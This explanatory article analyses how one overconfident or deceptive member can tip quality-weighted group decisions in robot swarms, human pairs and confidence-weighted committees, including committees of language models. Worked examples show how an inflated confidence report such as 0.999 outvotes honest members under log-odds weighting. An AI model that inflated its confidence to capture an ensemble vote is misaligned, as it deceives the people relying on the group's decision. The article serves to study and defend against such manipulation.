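# How One Misreporting Member Can Tip a Quality-Weighted Group Decision

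## How groups let reported quality decide the vote

In a quality-weighted group decision, a member's support for an option counts for more when that member reports higher quality or more confidence. Honeybee swarms choose nest sites this way. Engineers have copied the rule into swarms of small robots, and human juries and committees of AI models use versions of it. The rule works well when the reports are honest, but it gives extra influence to any member whose report is too high.

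For example, a swarm of 100 robots might have to gather at one of two sites. Site A has quality 1, the highest possible, and site B has quality 0.5. Each robot visits one site, measures its quality, and returns to advertise the site to its neighbours for a time proportional to the measurement, so A should get 100 seconds and B should get 50. One robot returns from B and advertises it for 100 seconds, as if B had quality 1. Its neighbours hear only that it favours B, so they cannot tell that it should have stopped after 50 seconds.

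That robot is a misreporter, a member whose reported quality or confidence is higher than its evidence warrants. The quality ratio, q, is the quality of the worse option divided by that of the better one, here 0.5. The closer q is to 1, the harder the decision. The gain, g, is the misreporter's signaling rate relative to that of an honest supporter of the best option, whose rate is 1. An honest supporter of B would signal at rate 0.5, but the faulty robot signals at 1, so its gain is 1. The gain would be above 1 if the robot kept advertising for longer than any honest supporter of A.

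### The best-of-n problem

The robots face a best-of-n problem, in which a group must agree on the best of n options when each member has only a noisy estimate of the options it has seen. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) used the phrase for honeybee swarms, which sample nest sites and then try to pick the best. Roboticists mostly work from the formal version that Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo (2017) set out in *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms*. *Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2026) still starts from that version before turning to the wider task of ranking every option.

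In the formal version, each option has a quality above 0 and no higher than 1. A swarm of N robots has decided once at least (1 − δ)N of them favour the same option. The required share, 1 − δ, is the quorum. The designer chooses δ and keeps it well below 0.5. If δ is 0, the decision must be unanimous. In *Keep calm and vote on*, a study of attacks on robot swarms, Canciani, Talamali and colleagues set the quorum at 80 robots out of 100.

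Each option also has a cost, defined as the average time a robot needs to take one sample of its quality. Robots do not measure this sampling time, but it biases the outcome because a nearby site collects visitors faster than a distant one, regardless of quality. If the better site is harder to reach, a plain head count can favour the worse site because more members came across it. Weighting votes by quality counteracts that bias.

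A more basic reason for weighting is that hardly any member can say which option is best. Most bees in a colony never visit a candidate site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. The robots that Canciani and colleagues simulated can store the position and quality of only one option. Because so few members can compare options themselves, the group has to compare them through the reports members exchange, using the strength of each report as a measure of quality.

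Weighting also helps groups cope with noisy measurements. Suppose two sites have qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.2. A member that measured each site once would rank them correctly about 64% of the time. Averaging a hundred independent measurements of each site would give the correct ranking more than 999 times in 1,000. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) describe robots whose individual estimates scatter very widely around the true value in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*. Because each robot advertises for a time proportional to its estimate, the swarm can still amplify a small real difference.

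Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, holds that if every juror is independently right more often than not, a majority verdict becomes more reliable as the jury grows. In its usual form, the theorem assumes that all jurors are equally competent and gives each one vote. Marshall, Brown and Radford, in *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making*, object that animals in a group differ in ability and in what they have seen, and that a group does better when its more accurate members count for more. They argue that the benefit is greatest when the group is small, its members differ widely in accuracy, or its average accuracy is poor. Relying on trust is awkward in such groups, because a heavily weighted member faces few others, or others that carry little weight.

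### Two families of weighting

In a single vote, each member states a choice and a confidence, and the group turns the confidence into a weight. The group codes one choice as +1 and the other as −1, multiplies each member's choice by that member's weight, and adds up the results. The sign of the total is the group's decision. If the reports can be trusted, the best weight for a confidence c is the logarithm of the odds of being right, log(c/(1 − c)).

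In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) illustrate the sum with three students judging a criminal suspect. One student votes "not guilty" with 76% confidence. The other two vote "guilty" with 51% confidence each, barely better than chance. Under a simple majority vote, the group would convict. But the confident student's vote has a weight of 1.15 and each of the other votes has a weight of 0.04, so the total is +1.07 and the group acquits.

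The acquittal is sound only if the first student's stated confidence of 76% matches how often such judgments are right, a property called calibration. If the student's evidence justified only 51%, all three weights would be equal and the majority's verdict would be the correct one. The method also works only if the students formed their opinions independently, since the same piece of evidence should not count twice because two people repeat it.

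In one variant, the group lets its most confident member decide alone. In another, it gives each member a constant weight based on that member's overall accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* distinguishes these constant weights from weights that follow the confidence a member states for each decision.

In repeated signalling, members advertise their opinions over and over, and no one adds up the votes. The standard example is the weighted voter model, which Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014) introduced in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*. A robot advertises its current opinion for a time that depends on the quality it measured. It then adopts an opinion at random from those its neighbours are advertising, travels to the corresponding site to measure it, and returns to advertise again. Better options win because their supporters advertise for longer, so other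 robots are more likely to pick them. Other designs keep the period fixed and send messages more frequently for a better option. Honeybee scouts vary both duration and frequency in the waggle dance, the movement they use to advertise a site.

Small differences compound. A very large swarm might start evenly split between two sites with q = 0.9, with all members updating at once by each copying one signal at random. At first there are 90 signals for B for every 100 for A, so A's share rises from 50% to about 53%. The next round starts from that larger share, and A has about 74% of the swarm after ten rounds and about 89% after twenty, though no member has compared the two sites.

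The two families expose a group to a misreporter in different ways. In a single vote, the inflated figure enters the sum once, and anyone who can see the ballots can question it. In repeated signalling, there may be no figure to question. The robots in Canciani and colleagues' study share only the location of their preferred site, not its quality, so exaggeration appears only as extra advertising. The misreporter also signals many times, and each neighbour it persuades starts advertising the site too. That neighbour's effect depends on how it then advertises. In the weighted voter model, it measures site B for itself and advertises it at the honest rate, so it spreads the misreporter's opinion without the exaggeration.

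### Wrong, stubborn and inflated members

A group member can back the wrong option, refuse to change its mind, or overstate an option's quality. These behaviors are separate, but they are easy to confuse because the most alarming member does all three. The literature calls a member that never changes its opinion but keeps influencing others a zealot. A zealot can still report quality accurately, for example by always advertising site B at exactly the rate B deserves. A misreporter can be willing to change its mind, and it can even be right about which site is best while exaggerating that site's merits.

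The table groups some of the models' members by what they do. The mimicking bee, which joins a dance without inspecting the site, comes from *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (List, Elsholtz and Seeley, 2009). The last three rows describe the malicious robots from Canciani and colleagues.

| Member | Backs the worse option | Refuses to change | Overstates quality |
|---|---|---|---|
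| Honest scout that has seen only the worse site | Yes | No | No |
| Zealot signalling at the honest rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mimicking bee (List and colleagues) | Sometimes | No | Yes, for any site but the best |
| Contrarian robot (Canciani and colleagues) | When that option is less popular | No | Yes |
| "Wishy-washy" robot (Canciani and colleagues) | On and off | No, it switches constantly | Yes |
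| "Sect" of zealots (Canciani and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the malicious robots overstate quality because they send a message at every time step, while honest robots send messages in proportion to the quality they measured. This is a demanding test of a swarm, but its results are hard to interpret. If a sect swings the decision, the cause may be its members' refusal to change their opinion, how often they send messages, or both. The remedies also differ, since limiting how often robots can send messages would curb inflated reports but would not affect a zealot that sends few messages and never changes its opinion.

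Zakir and colleagues model the combined effect of stubborn robots, robots that switch opinion based on their own readings, and tampered messages as one quantity, the probability that a robot's next update draws on something other than its peers' real opinions. This makes it convenient to compare decision rules across many kinds of disturbance, but the same probability could result from one robot with a large effect or several with small effects.

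### Noise, overconfidence and deception

Members can inflate their reports by honest mistake. In List and colleagues' model, a bee's error multiplies the true quality of a site, and she is as likely to overestimate by a given factor as to underestimate by it. At the noisier of the model's two main settings, bees judging a site of quality 10 typically estimate between 3.7 and 27, and about one in six estimates higher. A bee that overestimates a site misreports it for only one dance, and her next error may well go the other way. Because the errors affect all sites alike, a large group can average them out.

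Sincere overconfidence does not average out so easily, because the same member errs in the same direction each time. Meyen and colleagues note that people can judge their own accuracy in many situations but not in others. A mimicking bee can also mislead the group without lying. She has no measurement of her own, so she dances for about as long as the best site would deserve, whichever site she is dancing for, and the group receives a report with no evidence behind it.

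Marshall and colleagues look for the motive for deception in the members' interests. Bees in a colony share nearly all of their interests, so natural selection should favour honest reports. Unrelated animals foraging together share fewer, and one that raises a confident false alarm can scatter the others and eat the food they leave behind. Marshall and colleagues expect listeners in such groups to give less weight to stated confidence and to judge for themselves how reliable each groupmate is.

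A group may be unable to tell a faulty member from a dishonest one. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), which describes a protocol for robot swarms that record agreements on a blockchain, gives the example of a robot that sends wrong observations because its sensor is dirty. Other robots cannot distinguish it from one that is trying to mislead them. Engineers therefore often plan for Byzantine members, which may behave arbitrarily, including by lying about their answers, their confidence or both. Malicious robots can still do more harm than faulty ones, because they can coordinate and time an attack to exploit faults in others.

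### Three harms to the group

With a quorum of 80, the swarm of 100 robots can fail in three ways. Eighty robots may settle on site B, the wrong choice. Neither site may ever reach 80, leaving the swarm deadlocked. Or site A may reach 80 much later than it otherwise would. Canciani and colleagues call these failures wrong addressing, denial of service and slowdown, and they designed one type of attacker to cause each: the sect, the wishy-washy robots and the contrarians, respectively.

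The boundary between delay and deadlock depends on how long the group can wait, and bees without a nest can't wait indefinitely. Canciani and colleagues stopped their simulations after 10,000 time steps, so a swarm that would have agreed at step 10,001 counted as failing to decide.

The quorum also affects which harm is more likely. If the group requires unanimity, a single zealot for site B can block site A indefinitely, even if it signals weakly. At a quorum of 80, blocking A takes 21 zealots. A lower quorum lets the group finish sooner, but it also leaves less time for honest differences in signalling to compound, so a burst of inflated advertising early on may be enough for the worse site to reach the quorum.

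## How far one inflated report moves a single weighted vote

Small differences cannot compound in a single vote, so a misreporter's effect depends only on its weight and the honest margin. The honest margin for option A is the total weight of the honest members who back A minus the total weight of the honest members who back option B. A misreporter that backs B decides the outcome if its weight is greater than that margin.

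The exaggeration changes the outcome only when the margin lies between the weight the member deserves and the weight it claims. If the margin is smaller than the deserved weight, B would have won on a truthful report too, and if it is larger than the claimed weight, A wins anyway. The rule that turns confidence into weight determines how far the claimed weight can exceed the deserved one.

### Four rules for a committee of seven

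Suppose a committee of seven must choose between A and B, and A is the right answer. Six members report honestly. The seventh backs B on evidence that justifies a confidence of 0.55, but it may report any figure up to 1. On the first question, four of the honest members back A with a confidence of 0.55 each, and the other two back B with 0.65 each.

With equal votes, A wins by 4 to 3, and nothing the seventh member claims about its confidence can change the count.

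If each vote is weighted by the member's stated confidence, the four supporters of A have 4 × 0.55 = 2.2. The two sincere dissenters give B 1.3, so A leads by 0.9 before the seventh member votes. A truthful 0.55 from the seventh member brings B to 1.85, and A still wins. If the seventh member states 1.0 instead, B has 2.3 and wins. Under this rule, exaggeration can at most double a vote's weight, because confidence in a choice between two options runs from 0.5 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty.

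Under the log-odds rule, the weight ln(p/(1 − p)) is 0 for a guess and grows without limit as the confidence p approaches 1. On the first question, this rule picks B whatever the seventh member reports, because the four supporters of A have a total weight of 0.80 and the two dissenters have 1.24. If all six honest confidences are accurate, the committee's evidence happens to favour the wrong answer, and equal voting gets the question right only because it ignores how weak the majority's evidence is. Letting the most confident member decide also produces B, because the dissenters' confidence of 0.65 is higher than the supporters' 0.55.

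On the second question, all six honest members back A with a confidence of 0.7, and the seventh backs B. A wins 6 to 1 with equal votes, and 4.2 to at most 1 with confidence weights. Under the log-odds rule, each honest member has a weight of 0.85, for a total of 5.08. The seventh member loses if it states a confidence of 0.99, which gives it a weight of 4.60, but outvotes the other six if it states 0.999, which gives it 6.91. If the most confident member decides for the group, the seventh needs to state only 0.71 for B to win.

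| Rule | Report that wins the first question for B (4 against 2 and the misreporter) | Report that wins the second question for B (6 against the misreporter) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | None | None |
| Weight equal to confidence | Above 0.90 | None |
| Log-odds weight | Any, since B wins without the misreporter | Above 0.994 |
| Most confident member decides | Any, since B wins without the misreporter | Above 0.70 |

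Raising a report from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to its log-odds, more than the combined weight of two honest members who each state 0.7. The two figures look nearly the same to a person reading the ballots. Each further nine adds about another 2.3, so enlarging the committee is a weak defence. Twenty honest members who all state 0.7 would still lose to one member who states 0.99999996.

The defeat at 0.99 also depended on the other six being unanimous, and usually they won't be. Suppose the committee answers a long series of questions. Each honest member is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and always states 0.7. The seventh is right 55% of the time. All six honest members then agree on the right answer only about 12% of the time. If even one of them dissents, a seventh member stating 0.99 can outweigh whichever side it opposes. The next table gives the percentage of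 questions the committee gets right.

| Confidence the seventh member always states | Equal votes | Confidence weights | Log-odds weights | Most confident decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (accurate) | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 70.0 |
| 0.90 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| 0.99 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| 0.999 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

When the inflated report reaches 0.999, the least accurate member alone decides the log-odds committee's vote. Confidence weights do no harm here because the seventh member can only break ties between the others, as it would with an equal vote. They did harm on the first question because the honest members were closely divided and unsure.

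### Why log-odds weights are optimal, and for whom

The log-odds rule's appeal comes from a theorem that Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. They considered people who share an objective but differ in their ability to find the right course of action, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. If the members vote independently, their abilities are known, and the two options are equally likely to be right beforehand, no other rule is correct more often than a vote with log-odds weights.

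The reason is Bayes' rule. A member who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to vote for A when A is correct as when B is correct, so each such vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 7/3. Six of these votes raise even odds to about 161 to 1. If a member who really is right 99% of the time then votes for B, the committee should divide those odds by 99, which leaves 1.6 to 1 on A. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of weights, and the sign of the sum shows which option is more probable. No rule can do better than one that picks the more probable option for every possible pattern of votes.

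In this calculation, p is how often a member is actually right. A committee that relies on self-declared confidence uses the member's reported confidence instead. In the example, the seventh member's vote should divide the odds by 1.2, but the inflated report makes the committee divide them by 99 or 999. With a report of 0.999, the committee in the second question would choose B and calculate an 86% probability that B was right.

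The theorem's other conditions can fail along with this one. A member who lies on purpose does not share the group's objective, and members who have all read the same misleading document are not independent.

Replacing self-reports with a record of past performance helps, but it does not fully restore the theorem. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study a committee that estimates each member's competence from how many test questions they got right. They point out that no single rule is best for every set of true competences, so the committee can't know in advance which rule to adopt. Short records also produce extreme weights even when no one lies. A member who got three out of three test questions right has an estimated competence of 1, and so an infinite weight.

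A member who reports 1.0 gets infinite weight, so the rule needs a convention for handling such reports. Meyen and colleagues let one completely certain member make the whole group certain, but if two members are certain of opposite answers, Meyen and colleagues discard both votes and let the third member decide. Berend and Kontorovich count such a conflict as an error. Under either convention, a single member who reports 1.0 outvotes any number of colleagues who report some doubt.

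For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated competence minus one half. For members who are only slightly better than chance, it is roughly proportional to the log-odds weight, but it can never exceed 0.5. In the second question, each honest member would have a weight of 0.2, so a claim of certainty would count for two and a half honest members rather than an unlimited number. The cap also limits real experts, and Berend and Kontorovich note that this rule can't take advantage of one highly competent expert in the way the log-odds rule can.

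In the committee of seven, if the seventh member really is right 99% of the time, log-odds weights raise the committee's accuracy from 92.8% under equal votes to 99.0%. If that member is right only 55% of the time but states 0.99, they lower accuracy from 84.6% to 60.3%, a loss almost four times the gain. If these are the only two kinds of member who state 0.99, log-odds weights do better than equal votes on average only when more than about four in five of them really are right 99% of the time.

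An inflated report also makes the committee think it has become more reliable when it has become less reliable. Berend and Kontorovich prove that a log-odds committee with known competences errs with probability at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum over members of (p − ½) ln(p/(1 − p)) and p is a member's competence. With honest figures, this bound is 60% for the seven members, well above their true error rate of 15%. If the seventh member reports a competence of 0.999, the committee calculates a bound of 11%, as if it had recruited an expert, while its true error rate rises to 45%.

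The same threshold appears in work on committees of language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimal weights to questions with more than two answers, assuming each model's accuracy is known. It shows that the weighted committee is strictly better than its best member unless one model's weight equals or exceeds the combined weight of all the others. For one model alongside six with an accuracy of 0.7, that happens at an accuracy of 0.994, the same point at which the misreporter takes over in the second question. The rule gives a single member control at that level because a member that really was that accurate should have it.

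The weight in Ai and colleagues' version is ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), where K is the number of possible answers. With four answers instead of two, a misreporter would have to state a confidence above 0.99997 to outvote six united members at 0.7. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong, so a united majority is harder to overturn. But the misreporter can still overcome this extra protection by stating a higher number, and language models often overstate their confidence even without being prompted to.

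Both this method and the one in Stan and Napoletano (2026), *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, keep the logarithm but take reliability from a source other than the member's own report. Stan and Napoletano estimate reliability from questions with known answers, and shuffling every stated confidence in 4,500 recorded deliberations did not change their results.

### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

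Statisticians measure this kind of fragility by an estimate's breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of seven numbers it is one in seven, because one extreme number can move the mean arbitrarily far. For the median it is four in seven, because with three corrupted numbers the median still lies within the range of the four honest ones.

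Weighted votes fit this framework if each vote is written as a signed number, positive for A and negative for B. In the second question, the honest members contribute +0.85 each, and a misreporter who states 0.999 contributes −6.91. The log-odds rule takes the sign of the sum, which is also the sign of the mean. The mean here is −0.26, so B wins. The median of the same seven numbers is +0.85, so A would win if the rule used the median instead. With an odd number of members and no one at exactly 0.5, the sign of the median matches the majority's choice, so using the median gives the same result as an equal vote.

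Confidence weights fall between the two. They also use a mean, but no number in it can exceed 1, so no member can push the result arbitrarily far. A decision between two options can flip even if the total stays finite, so it is more useful to count how many misreporters a flip requires. In a committee of seven whose honest members all back A at 0.7, one misreporter is enough under log-odds weights or when the most confident member decides. Under confidence weights it takes three, each claiming certainty, and under equal votes it takes four. Capping or trimming the weights makes a log-odds vote harder to flip.

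The median's resistance does not help when the honest members split three against three. The seventh member then decides the outcome, as it would under equal votes, where its vote alone is enough and exaggerating gains it nothing.

A group can also use confidence only to decide who votes. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models members who learn from feedback how reliable they are and abstain when their confidence is too low. Everyone else casts an equal vote. An overconfident member of such a group can add at most one vote that it should have withheld.

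### Pairs of people who share their confidence

People rarely calculate log-odds, but they give more weight to a colleague who sounds sure. Psychologists have mostly studied this in pairs, where the tipping condition is simplest because the honest margin is just the other person's weight. Under any rule that gives more weight to more confidence, the more confident partner therefore wins a disagreement.

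*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) reports the best-known experiments, in which two people looked for a faint target in the same kind of display. Six striped patches appeared for 85 milliseconds, followed after a pause by six more. In one of the two intervals, one patch, the target, had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose an interval. If their choices differed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer. Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity by how steeply their answers shifted from one interval to the other as the difference in contrast grew, and measured the pair's sensitivity in the same way from their joint answers.

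In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity were significantly more sensitive than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, secretly adding visual noise to one person's display made the partners unequal on randomly chosen trials. The pairs lost their advantage on those trials but kept it when both partners had the same amount of noise. When one person's sensitivity was less than 0.4 times the other's, most pairs did worse than the better member would have done alone.

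Two experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of learning the right answers. In one, 14 pairs could exchange only their choices, and a randomly selected partner settled each disagreement. These pairs did not outperform their better members, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial and could have worked out who was more reliable. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned whether they had been right, and they still outperformed their better members. The benefit seems to come from something partners convey on each trial, most likely their confidence.

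Bahrami and colleagues compared four explanations that predict a pair's sensitivity from the individual sensitivities s₁ and s₂. If partners settle disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair's sensitivity should be the average, (s₁ + s₂)/2. If they learn who is better and follow that person, it should equal the larger of the two. If they could share everything they saw, including how noisy it was, it should reach √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's sensitivity. If they share only their confidence, it should be (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Only this last formula was consistent with all three experiments in which partners could talk. The pairs that could exchange only their choices fell well short of it and did about as well as their better members, as the second explanation predicts.

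The √2 arises because the partners share only their confidence, which in the model reflects the perceived difference in contrast divided by the noise in each person's own vision. As *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains, a listener who receives only this ratio can't recover its two parts. A strong impression from a poor observer and a weaker one from a good observer can produce the same ratio. When the pair adds their ratios, the less sensitive partner contributes as much noise as the other but less signal.

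For two equally sensitive people, the formula predicts that the pair will be 1.41 times as sensitive as either person alone. If the weaker partner has a fraction r of the stronger partner's sensitivity, the pair has (1 + r)/√2 times the stronger partner's sensitivity. The pair therefore does worse than the stronger partner alone when r is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With r = 0.2, the pair has 85% of the stronger partner's sensitivity and would do better to let that person decide alone. The data followed this pattern closely. A straight line fitted to the second experiment's data had a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 0.74, while the model predicts 0.71 for both.

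This loss occurs even though the model assumes that both partners communicate their confidence accurately. If the weaker partner instead doubles every confidence signal and the listener doesn't correct for it, the pair's sensitivity becomes (s₁ + 2s₂)/√5, where s₁ is the stronger partner's sensitivity and s₂ the weaker's. The pair then does worse than its better member whenever s₂/s₁ is below about 0.62, so some pairs that would have gained from honest sharing lose when the weaker partner exaggerates.

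Well-matched pairs of younger people also benefit. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* reports that pairs were on average 13% more sensitive than their better member in a younger group and 25% more sensitive in an older one.

### Overconfident partners and partners who defer too much

A listener does not have to take confidence at face value. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) compared real joint decisions by 29 pairs of men with a computer rule that always took the more confident partner's answer. The rule did better than the better member when the ratio of the partners' sensitivities was above 0.6, and worse when it was below. Real pairs matched the rule when the partners were nearly equal in sensitivity and did better than the rule when the ratio was below 0.8.

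The difference seems to come from how people judge each other's confidence. Bang and colleagues measured how well each man's confidence separated his right answers from his wrong ones. Pairs tended to side with the partner whose confidence was more informative, and this accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in whose answer prevailed. The men did 256 trials together and saw the correct answer each time, so they had a long record to judge by, which a committee that meets once does not have.

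Overconfidence can still harm decisions when people interact. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites an earlier study in which working together increased the decision errors of overconfident pairs more than those of underconfident or well-calibrated ones. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) later tested 105 pairs on general knowledge in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. They had first measured each person's usual confidence across unrelated tests, and some pairs combined a habitually confident person with a habitually unconfident one.

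The accuracy of these mixed pairs rose by 4.6 percentage points over their individual answers when they saw only each other's answers and numerical confidence ratings, and by 10.3 points when they could talk. Pairs of two unconfident people gained 8.7 points from seeing the ratings and 6.6 from talking, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the confident partner may dominate when the other has only a number to judge by, and that conversation makes the confident partner give reasons. The study did not track influence question by question, so this remains an interpretation. Its accuracy scores were also rather unreliable, and habitual confidence differs from overconfidence because some confident people are right to be confident.

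People also commonly make the opposite error of weighting opinions too equally. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found that partners in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other nearly equal weight whatever their real difference in competence. They did so even when they received feedback about the gap or were offered money for accurate joint decisions. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the study involved 98 men working in pairs. The more competent partners were right about 70% of the time, so they should have deferred in about 30% of disagreements, but they deferred in more than 40%. The less competent partners should have deferred in about 70% of disagreements but did so in only about half.

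Whether partners decide privately before negotiating can affect how much weight they give each other. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* describes experiments in which the same pairs worked both ways. When they made private decisions first, they gave too much credit to the less reliable partner. When they negotiated without deciding privately first, the more reliable partner dominated, and pairs that had previously gained nothing from working together improved. Private ballots keep opinions independent, which the log-odds theorem requires, but they may also encourage people to treat every ballot as equally good.

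Equality bias wastes real expertise, but it offers some protection against inflated reports. Meyen and colleagues estimated its strength in seven groups of three students, who judged from short sequences of coloured disks whether a coin was fair. The groups chose the better-supported answer in 76.2% of trials. Log-odds weighting of the students' private answers did equally well, while a simple majority vote reached 66.7%. Log-odds weights fitted the groups' decisions best when each was raised to the power of 0.67, which brings large and small weights closer together.

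With that exponent, the six honest members in the second question for the committee of seven have a total weight of 5.4, and the misreporter stating 0.999 has only 3.7, so A wins. The misreporter would need to state about 0.999995 to change the result. This extrapolates the estimate far beyond the experiment, where the evidence never justified an individual confidence above 88%. One statistical comparison also found that ordinary log-odds weights explained the decisions about as well. Honest people can also misreport mildly. On the hardest sequences, where the evidence justified a confidence of 50%, the students stated about 55% on average.

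Larger groups seem to dilute the influence of a confident member who is wrong. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) had groups of two, three or four people move markers across a touchscreen until everyone had reached the same one of four targets. They could see each other's hands but could not speak. Groups were more likely to choose the answers of people who had privately reported more confidence. This effect was weaker in larger groups, especially for people whose answer was wrong. Even so, only 11 of the 44 groups were more accurate than their best member.

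## How one stubborn advocate gains followers when members copy each other

When members copy each other repeatedly instead of voting once, a misreporter's influence depends heavily on whether it ever changes its mind. The simplest case is a zealot, a member that never does, in a group where all options are equally good and all members signal at the same rate.

### Zealots in the plain voter model

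At each step of the voter model, a randomly chosen member adopts the opinion of another randomly chosen member. The group is well mixed if every member is equally likely to hear every other. Members keep no record of what they have heard and do not check how popular an opinion is.

Without zealots, a finite group drifts until everyone agrees, and each option's chance of winning equals its starting share, as Mobilia, Petersen and Redner explain in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007). If there is one zealot for site B and none for site A, B is certain to win. Once all the ordinary members (everyone except the zealot) back B, nobody is left to spread A, so the group stays there. If they all back A, that agreement never lasts, because the zealot keeps reintroducing B. From any other split, a long enough run of members happening to copy B will bring the whole group to B, and with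 unlimited time such a run will occur.

*Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (Nakajima and Masuda, 2013) gives an exact formula for the average time zealots take to win over the whole group. With one zealot, 50 ordinary members who all start out favoring the other option, and two equally good options, the formula gives about 83 rounds. A round is the time in which each ordinary member updates once on average. In larger groups, the time grows in proportion to size, at roughly 1.6 rounds per ordinary member.

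If both sites have zealots, neither side can win for good. Let Z_A and Z_B be the numbers of zealots for A and B, and let x be the share of ordinary members who back A. In a large group, the long-run probability density of x is proportional to

x^(Z_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(Z_B − 1).

Braha and de Aguiar (2026) prove this in *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* and give the exact distribution for a group of any size. On average, A's share equals its share of the zealots, Z_A/(Z_A + Z_B).

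With one zealot on each side, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so every split is equally likely. Mobilia and colleagues reported this result in 2007. In Braha and de Aguiar's exact version, a group with any number n of ordinary members has n + 1 possible counts for A, each with probability 1/(n + 1). If such a group needs a quorum of 80%, A and B each have it about 20% of the time, though never permanently, and the group has no decision the remaining 60% of the time.

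More zealots on each side keep the group closer to an even split. With two per side, each option has a majority of at least 80% about 10% of the time. With ten per side, this falls to less than 0.2% of the time. Mobilia and colleagues point out that the spread depends on the number of zealots, not their share of the group. Fifty zealots per side keep the split within about five percentage points of even most of the time, whether the group has a thousand ordinary members or a million.

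Braha and de Aguiar's formula also works when Z_A and Z_B are not whole numbers, so it can account for loudness. A zealot affects the group only through its signals, so one zealot with a gain of 5 has the same effect as five zealots with a gain of 1. If one zealot promotes B with a gain of 5 and another promotes A with a gain of 1, B's average share is five-sixths. B has at least 80% of the ordinary members about 67% of the time, and A has at least 80% about 0.03% of the time. If both zealots had a gain of 1, A and B would be equally likely to reach 80%.

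If two opposing zealots each signal less in total than one ordinary member, both exponents are negative and the group spends most of its time near one extreme or the other. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, also describes this two-peaked distribution of opinion changing to a single peak as zealotry increases.

### Adding quality

In the weighted voter model, better options get more advertising, which normally protects a group from a bad start. Valentini and colleagues show that in a very large swarm without zealots, any initial support for the better site grows until everyone backs it, so unanimous support for the worse site is unstable. A zealot for the worse site interferes by ensuring that the site always has some support.

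The equations in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) are a starting point for finding how much support the zealot keeps. In the simplest swarm, robots follow the direct-switch rule, which means that each robot adopts whatever opinion it hears. Other rules for responding to a contrary opinion considerably change how much damage the zealots do. Antonic and colleagues assume that zealots intend to disrupt the decision, so the zealots signal at the maximum rate whichever option they promote.

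A and B are now the shares of ordinary members who back site A and site B, so A + B = 1. Site A has quality 1 and site B has quality q. All the zealots promote B, and z is their number divided by the number of ordinary members. Supporters of A produce a signal volume of A, ordinary supporters of B produce qB, and the zealots produce z. A member that listens at random hears A with probability A/(A + qB + z) and B with probability (qB + z)/(A + qB + z).

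A's share rises when supporters of B hear A and falls when supporters of A hear B. Its rate of change is therefore

dA/dt = B × A/(A + qB + z) − A × (qB + z)/(A + qB + z),

which simplifies to

dA/dt = A[(1 − q)B − z]/(A + qB + z).

The denominator is always positive, so A gains support when (1 − q)B is greater than z and loses support when it is smaller. The term (1 − q)B measures A's advantage in encounters between ordinary members, where A makes converts at a rate of 1 and B at a rate of q. The term z is the zealots' contribution, which A can't reduce because zealots never convert. The two terms balance when B = z/(1 − q). If z is 1 − q or more, they can't balance while A has any support, and the whole group moves to B.

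For k zealots with gain g among S ordinary members, the zealots' signal volume per ordinary member is gk/S, which takes the place of z. Multiplying the balancing share by S gives the number of followers:

followers ≈ gk/(1 − q).

The zealots take the whole group when gk reaches S(1 − q).

The number of followers does not depend on the size of the group. Following one zealot's recruits in a large group that mostly backs A shows why. In each round, the zealot persuades about g members. Each recruit advertises B at the honest rate q, so it persuades about q others before it hears A again and switches back. Those recruits persuade about q² more, and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … is 1/(1 − q), which is 2 when q = 0.5 and 10 when q = 0.9. The chain of honest members who pass the opinion on is therefore longer when site B is better.

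### How the formula compares with published results

Antonic and colleagues solved their equations numerically. The follower formula comes from a short derivation from those equations, with the gain added. It can be checked against several published results.

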